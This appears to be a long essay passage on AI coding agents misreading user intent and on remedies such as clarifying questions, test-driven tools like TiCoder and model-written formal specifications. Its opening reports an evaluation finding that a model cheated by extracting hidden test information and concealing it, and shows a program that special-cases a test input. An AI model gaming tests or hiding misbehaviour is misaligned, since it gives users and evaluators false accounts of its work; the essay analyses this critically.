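A weak test does more harm when a model looks for the easiest way to pass it. Suppose the organiser gives the agent her example, [1,2,3,2,4] and [1,3,4], as a test. This program passes:

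```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    if numbers == [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]:
        return [1, 3, 4]
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

For all other lists, it keeps one copy of each number, so people who entered twice stay in the draw. A developer who had merely misread her request would not have written the second and third lines.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found such behaviour in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a success as cheating if the model achieved it by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task it used its intermediate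 submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depends on how one counts these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
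| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although both describe the same attempts by the same model. The highest measures how well the model passes the checks, and the lowest comes closer to measuring how well it does what METR wanted. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

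Extracting the answer is a different failure from misreading "remove duplicates". The text allows the reading in which a model keeps one copy of each number, and a clearer sentence would prevent it. But when a model uses a strategy the task disallows, it has violated a requirement it was already given, so better requirements are unlikely to be enough.

It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. METR believes that the wording of a task can influence how often models cheat, and "make the tests pass" arguably encourages the program above. One could ask the model in a separate conversation whether the organiser would accept that program. If it says no but writes the program anyway, it had the information it needed. Concealment also suggests that the model had this information, and METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

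A model can miss a requirement that it can interpret, even when it gains nothing by missing it. The models that Yang and colleagues tested met almost any requirement when it was given alone, but could miss the same requirement in a list of 19. A shorter list may help with these failures, but it would not help with a model that exploits the tests.

### Writing the specification first

Some tools try to prevent misunderstandings by having the model write documents before any code. In GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, the model turns a request into requirements, then into a technical plan and a list of tasks, and the user can correct each document before coding starts. Lahiri thinks Spec Kit improves traceability, the ability to follow a piece of code back to the requirement behind it. But the requirements remain in natural language, and he points out that no tool can mechanically check the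 code against them.

None of the experiments above tested these tools, but several bear on whether such documents would help a model. When Laban and colleagues repeated all the pieces of an instruction in one last message, GPT-4o's average score on four kinds of task rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored when given the full instruction at the start. The Decoder reports that they therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to have the model summarise the requests and to start a new conversation from the summary. A requirements document could serve as that summary and leave out proposals the user rejected. It would have to stay short, however, because models missed more requirements as Yang and colleagues added to the list.

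The documents may help the user more. For the prize draw, the model might write "The program shall keep the first occurrence of each number and discard the rest." This is the same guess as using `dict.fromkeys`, but the organiser can read it and object. If she approves it unread, the guess becomes an official requirement, and anyone who later compares the code with the document will find that they match.

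## Recovering intent through questions, tests and generated specifications

An agent that sees two readings of "remove duplicates" can ask the organiser which one she means, instead of writing its guess into a document for her to approve. For this to work, the agent has to notice that the request is unclear and ask a question she can answer.

### Deciding when to ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when details are missing. They had GPT-4o turn each of the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified into a short summary that omitted most of the details. An agent received either the full report or the summary, and could question a simulated user, a model that had the full report. Ideally, the agent would always ask questions when given a summary and never when given a full report.

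| Model | What the instructions said about questions | Asked although it had the full report | Failed to ask about a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | It may ask if anything is unclear | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Check that nothing is missing | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Check that nothing is missing | 95% | 9% |
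| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three | 0% | 100% |

If the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test was fairly easy, because the summaries had visibly lost their code snippets and error messages. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally unclear reports contain more of these details, so they look more complete than they are.

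When most requests are clear, even a modest rate of needless questions can make most interruptions needless. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are unclear. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would produce clarifying questions for about 18 of those 20 and about 19 of the 80 clear ones, so just over half of the interruptions would be needless.

For *HumanEvalComm* (2024), other researchers rewrote 164 short programming problems by hand, making an ambiguous, an inconsistent and an incomplete version of each, so that a model would need to ask a question before it could write the right program. Training on such cases seems to help. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that 51.93% of a specially trained model's questions were good, compared with 23.03% of DeepSeek Chat's.

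A different approach is to check whether the answer to a question would change the program. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model list many possible questions, each with two plausible answers. A first filter removes questions that are unrelated to the program's behaviour or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs for each answer, and the tool runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two of the programs for one answer agree on a result and at least two of the programs for the other agree on a different result.

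For "remove duplicates", the tool would keep a question about whether to retain one copy of a number that occurs twice, because the two answers give different results for [1,2,3,2,4]. It would discard a question about whether to write a loop or a list comprehension. It would also discard a question about whether the list might contain ten million numbers, because the answer affects only the program's speed and the tool compares only outputs.

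The test set had 419 unclear problems, each with a list of questions that a model should ask, and 80 clear ones. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself what to ask, 59% of its questions were on the lists, but they covered only 15% of the listed questions. With CONTRA, the figures were 50% and 37%. But CONTRA only raised the share of correct programs on the unclear problems from 62.5% to 64.6%. GPT-5.5 may have guessed many of the answers without asking, or a program may have failed because of one remaining gap even after the user had filled the others.

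### What the answers gain

Answers helped much more in a benchmark with larger projects. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, for which clients had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client that has the complete requirements, without a limit on the length of the conversation. It then writes the software without further help. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every test.

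| What the agent had to work with | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The client's first request | 6% | 5% |
| The first request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's results with the first request and its results with the complete requirements (43 of 69 percentage points). GPT-6 Astra had the best result of the nine models that could ask questions, at 67%.

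Part of the jump from 6% probably has little to do with the client's goals. The tests run the software and read its output, so the software must use the same commands and formats as the tests. No agent could guess all of these from a client's first message, and Li and colleagues explicitly tell the agents to ask about them. A real client might accept different commands, as the pylint user would presumably have accepted diagrams from a function with another name.

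Getting an answer from the client did not always lead to correct software. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent about the requirements in a separate session, so that the quiz couldn't give the programming session any hints. Depending on the model, the agents gave wrong answers about 2.8% to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained to them. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, an agent explained the requirement correctly but wrote software that failed its tests. These errors occurred at the same two hand-offs as in the prize draw, from text to interpretation and from interpretation to code, but inside a single agent.

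The simulated client is also easier to work with than a real one. A second model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent receives it, and the client never changes her mind, because the tasks use the requirements that the real client finally settled on. In the real conversations, an average of 31% of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation, and clients may have thought of some of these only when they saw early versions. The benchmark may also be biased toward GPT-6 Astra, which helped write the tasks and tests and then came first, though two human reviewers checked the tasks. Several of the researchers work for Upwork.

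*Ambig-SWE* required the models to ask questions, and the answers raised the success rate by up to 74% over the summaries alone. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached only 54% of its own.

Agents seem better at finding out the purpose of a change than the details of the code and data it has to fit. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what three agents had established before coding with a checked list of what they needed to know. All three did best on the purpose and scope of the change. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covered only 42.0% of the points about code structure and 41.9% of those about the meaning of the data.

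### The cost of needless questions

A question is worth asking if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of answering. If an answer takes the organiser five minutes and a wrong guess would cost her five hours, the agent should ask whenever p is above 1 in 60. By this standard nearly every doubtful point deserves a question.

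But c rises with the number of questions, because someone asked thirty questions will start to answer carelessly. The user may also not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives two conditions for a useful question: the answer is likely to affect success, and a typical user can provide it. Irrelevant answers also do harm, according to the paper, because they fill the model's input with material it can't use.

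In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.0 questions when it had to ask, and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they obtained about the same amount of information. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting the problem wouldn't know.

A low rate of needless questions may only mean that an agent rarely asks. Fang and colleagues ran three tools with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, asked questions on 32.5% of the clear problems, while Claude Code and CONTRA did so on 5%. On the unclear problems, Claude Code asked 6% of the questions it should have asked, and CONTRA asked 21%.

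An agent could also finish the work and then report what it decided. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for Claude Code that does this. In their demonstration, a user asks the agent for "Brotli decoding support" (Brotli is a compression format) in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent makes a small edit and reports success. The add-on then lists five decisions the user might want to review. One is that Brotli needs a newer version of a supporting library than the project requires, so users with the old version won't get the feature even though the documentation describes it.

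In 40 small tasks from real projects, the add-on found 262 decisions. The agent's own report left out 116 of them, and only a separate review by a second model found those. A list like this doesn't interrupt the user, but five decisions are a lot to read about a one-line request, and a user who skips the list gains nothing from it. In the demonstration, the report took 90 seconds to produce, more than twice as long as the code.

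### TiCoder and the shared elements of two lists

Questions in ordinary language can be ambiguous as well. "Do you want duplicates in the result?" might refer to duplicates in one list or across both. TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities, shows the user a concrete input and output and asks whether the output is right. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

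1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each an input with a proposed output.
2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. She answers yes, no or undefined, which means that the function isn't meant for such an input.
5. After a yes, the tool discards the candidates that fail the test. After a no, it discards those that produce the rejected output.
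6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of useful tests or reaches a limit, and then shows her the remaining programs and the tests she approved.

To find the most even division, the tool gives each test a score:

score = min(passes, failures) ÷ max(passes, failures)

A test that half of the candidates pass scores 1, and one that all of them pass or all of them fail scores 0.

Lahiri illustrates the method with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." Suppose the model writes these four programs for lists `a` and `b`:

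```python
[x for x in a if x in b]                     # A
list((Counter(a) & Counter(b)).elements())   # B
list(dict.fromkeys(x for x in a if x in b))  # C
sorted(set(a) & set(b))                      # D
```

A and B can return the same number more than once. C and D return each number once, C in the order of the first list and D in ascending order. The first two tests below are Lahiri's, and the third is an addition to show a second round:

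| Lists | Proposed output | Programs that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [2,3] | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] | [2,2] | A, B | 1 |
| [3,1,2] and [2,3] | [3,2] | A, B, C | ⅓ |

The tool shows the user the test that scored 1. She says no, because she wants each shared number once, and the tool discards A and B. Of the remaining two programs, C passes the last test and D fails it, so that test's score rises to 1. If she says yes to it, only C is left. She has then settled two questions that her request left open, without reading any code.

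However, she might not care about the order, and the tool doesn't let her answer "either will do". If she says yes because [3,2] looks fine, the tool discards D, which would also have satisfied her. Discarding D is harmless, but the tool keeps the approved test to check later versions, and that test will reject a program that returns [2,3]. She has approved an unsound specification, in the sense used in the earlier section on formal specifications.

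### The study with fifteen programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 people choose among short programs with and without the tool. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the paper lists nine as academics. Each participant did three Python tasks. Each task had five programs, four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from the benchmark.

| What the participant did before choosing | Chose correctly | Average time |
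|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all five programs appeared at once | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Said whether two tests were right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Participants found the work less demanding with either version of the tool.

Discarding programs explains only a small part of the improvement. Correct answers to the tests left three or four programs, so someone picking at random would have been right 25% to 33% of the time, up from 20%. The tests probably also helped people understand the task. Participants without tests struggled to phrase their questions about a task until they thought of an example.

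Each percentage rests on only about 15 choices. The tasks were benchmark exercises for beginners. The researchers made sure that the tests would eliminate at least one wrong program, and participants couldn't change the request or the code. GPT-3.5 also wrote much worse programs than current models do. The study is good evidence that examples help people judge short functions, but it provides little evidence that they would help with a web shop or a payroll system.

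The study did expose a risk of the method, which is that a user's wrong answer makes the tool discard the correct program, so the user can no longer choose it. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant agreed when the tool proposed 0 as the output for [1,2,4,6], but when they had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a test. They also suspect that people might have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it.

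The researchers then ran the method on hundreds of short Python problems, using the reference solution in place of a user. On the MBPP collection, GPT-4-turbo's first program was right 69.8% of the time. The tool's top choice was right 80.7% of the time after one yes-or-no answer and 83.1% after five. The paper also reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points across all models when the simulated user corrects wrong outputs in up to five rounds. That figure looks like a mistake, because the 14 gains in the paper's table average 33.5 points, and those for the GPT-4 models are between 16 and 22. Since a reference solution never misreads a test, these gains are an upper bound for real users.

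People may need to answer only a few questions. According to *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on the tool, it took an average of 1.7 questions on MBPP to reach a test that matched the user's intent.

### Errors that every candidate shares

TiCoder can only choose among the candidate programs it is given. For about 13% of the MBPP problems, none of GPT-4-turbo's 100 candidates was correct. With five corrected outputs, TiCoder reached 85.7% accuracy out of a possible 86.9%, so further questions could have added at most 1.2 percentage points.

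Suppose a shop wants to find the customers who appear on both of two mailing lists, and one list has "Ann@example.com" where the other has "ann@example.com". The shop regards them as the same customer, but all four programs above treat them as different because Python distinguishes capital letters. A test about capitals therefore can't separate the candidates, so it scores 0 and the tool will probably never show it to the user. If the tool did show such a test and the user approved it, all four programs would fail, which would at least show that new ones are needed.

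More candidates help if the right reading is merely rare. If a model chooses the organiser's reading of "remove duplicates" 5% of the time, ten programs will more likely than not all miss it, but the probability that a hundred all miss it is only 0.6%. Even then, a test that separates five programs from the other 95 scores only 5/95, or about 0.05, so the tool will first ask her about anything that divides the candidates more evenly.

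CONTRA avoids some of this by having the model write programs for both answers to each question, even when one is unlikely. But the model first has to generate the question. If it doesn't account for capital letters, it won't write a program that ignores them under either method.

### Specifications that models write

Models can also write postconditions, which specify what must hold for every input, while a test covers only one. Lahiri reports an early result on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Postconditions that models wrote from natural-language descriptions caught about one in eight of the bugs, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that observes a program running and infers what always holds. Daikon's conditions reflect what the program does, including its mistakes, whereas a condition based on the description can conflict with the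 program's behavior.

More recent systems write full specifications for proof tools. Lahiri describes VeriStruct, which works in Verus, a language for proving properties of Rust programs. VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules, including linked lists, hash maps and B-trees. These are textbook structures, and a model's training data contains thousands of descriptions of what a linked list should do, but none of the organiser's prize draw.

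When a generated specification is wrong, it helps to know which part of the request it got wrong. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, present VeriSpecGen, which writes specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It splits the request into single requirements, writes tests for each, and records which tests and which clauses of the specification belong to which requirement. The shared elements could look like this:

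| Requirement | Clause | A result that the clause should reject for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|
| Only shared elements | x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b | [1,2] |
| All shared elements | x ∈ a and x ∈ b ⇒ x ∈ result | [] |
| No repeats | No two positions hold the same element | [2,2] |

If the specification accepts the empty list, the tool traces the failure to the requirement for all shared elements and repairs only that clause. With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen solved 86.6% of the tasks in a benchmark for writing Lean specifications and beat other methods by up to 31.8 percentage points.

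The tracing starts with a model's list of requirements. If the model reads the request as asking for repeats, the table loses its last row, along with the test that would have exposed the omission, yet every remaining clause still traces to a requirement. The 86.6% measures agreement with what the benchmark's makers meant by their descriptions, which are presumably clearer than a customer's.

### Translating the specification back

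Bertrand Meyer translated his mathematical description of the line-breaking problem back into English so that other people could check it. Some tools now have a model do this translation. One of them, Claimcheck, works with Dafny, in which a programmer can state a lemma, a claim about the program that Dafny then proves. The proof doesn't establish that the lemma matches what the customer asked for.

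fernanda's newsletter *New open tool*, from the team that made the tool, explains that a model translates the lemma into English without seeing the original requirement, and the tool then compares the translation with the requirement and flags disagreements. A model that had seen the requirement might simply repeat it. The tool's documentation, as reproduced on Socket's *claimcheck* page, adds that different models do the translation and the comparison by default.

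The faulty Dafny specification for shared elements, which accepts an empty list as the result, might read "Every element of the result is in both lists, and the result has no repeats" when translated back into English. A reader comparing this with the request to find the shared elements could notice that the specification doesn't require the program to find any.

The comparison fails when the same mistake occurs in both translations. Suppose a traffic engineer asks for a signal to stay red until a train has passed, and a model writes this with the "until" of temporal logic. The formula also requires that a train eventually pass, which the engineer never meant. A second model translates it back as "The signal stays red until a train has passed." The two sentences match, so the comparison doesn't reveal the extra requirement. Using a different model for each step helps only if the models tend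 to make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may well share this one.

The comparison can't resolve an ambiguous request either. If the lemma states that the program keeps one copy of each number, an accurate translation will state the same, and a comparing model will probably accept that as a match for "remove duplicates". The audit of the dialysis requirements had a similar weakness, because the formulas could all be consistent with each other and still describe something the designers didn't want. The team built claimcheck for a hackathon, and the newsletter gives no figures for how many mismatches the tool catches.

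### From protocol prose to a verified parser

3DGen covers the whole distance from an English document to proved code, but only for parsers, which check whether incoming data has the right format and pick out its parts. Lahiri describes the route:

1. Several AI agents read the RFC that describes a protocol.
2. They write the format of the messages in 3D, a small language made for this purpose.
3. A tool derives test messages from the 3D description, and the agents revise the description when the results look wrong.
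4. A compiler called EverParse turns the finished description into a parser in C or Rust, with a proof that the parser is correct and uses memory safely.

The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including those of DNS, which looks up internet addresses. Nobody writes these parsers by hand, so the system completely removes the developer's hand-off for this narrow kind of program.

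The step from the RFC to the 3D description remains unproved, because the proof starts from the description. The test messages can expose mistakes in the description but can't rule them out. Suppose an RFC defines a length field that counts the whole message, but the agents take it to count only the part after the header. EverParse would still produce a memory-safe parser with a valid proof, but the parser would reject correct messages. The students who programmed ICMP found seven answers to a very similar question about where a checksum ends. A test would catch the mistake only if it checked the parser against real traffic or against a program written by people who had read the RFC correctly.

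Still, the unproved part is much smaller than before. To check the parser, a person can compare two descriptions of a message format without reading the C code. The format description doesn't cover what a computer should do after reading the message, so a phrase such as "may be zero" in the ICMP standard could cause trouble even with a perfect parser.

### Whether a specification is easier to check than code

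All these methods end with someone approving the result, and Lahiri argues that this has to be the user. One can test a program against its specification, but there is nothing comparable to test the specification against, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Tests, altered outputs and comparisons between documents can serve as proxies for her judgment. Lahiri wants better proxies, but he doesn't think they can replace her.

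Most of the evidence he surveys comes from his own group at Microsoft Research. He co-wrote the papers on TiCoder, the postconditions and 3DGen, and wrote the one on scoring completeness by altering outputs. He also uses the article to call for investment in this research. This doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders have tested them less than the number of systems suggests.

The argument is sound for the prize draw, where the organiser alone decides what she wants, but it needs adjusting when somebody else has the authority to decide. The users of the bankruptcy tools could not have said whether the tools were right, because that was for the courts to decide. Similarly, Arm decides what its processors should do.

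People with the authority to judge a specification may also be unable to judge it reliably. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers missed about half of the incorrect postconditions. Neither that experiment nor the TiCoder study shows that a specification takes less effort to review than the program it describes. The experiment had no comparison group that reviewed code, and everyone in the TiCoder study read code, whether or not they had also judged tests.

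An advantage of specifications is that a single review can serve many versions of a program. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to review a program and 20 to review its specification. For one version, reviewing the specification saves 10 minutes. If an agent rewrites the program ten times and a verifier checks each version against the same specification, the reviewer spends 20 minutes instead of 300. Lahiri similarly says that one good class invariant, a condition that holds for a whole module, can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions. The saving from reusing the review disappears if the requirements change with every version, and any error the specification fails to rule out could appear in all ten programs.

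People may find it easier to review what a specification allows than to review the specification itself. The experts who rated the faulty specification for shared elements as strong had read its formulas. A tool could instead have shown them that the specification accepts an empty list as the output for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4]. Anyone who can use the program could say whether that is right. Lahiri's procedure for altering correct outputs already produces such examples, and TiCoder already provides a way to check them with users. Combining the two would still miss any fault that no altered output exposes, such as the wrong order in the prize draw if the tool never reorders a list.
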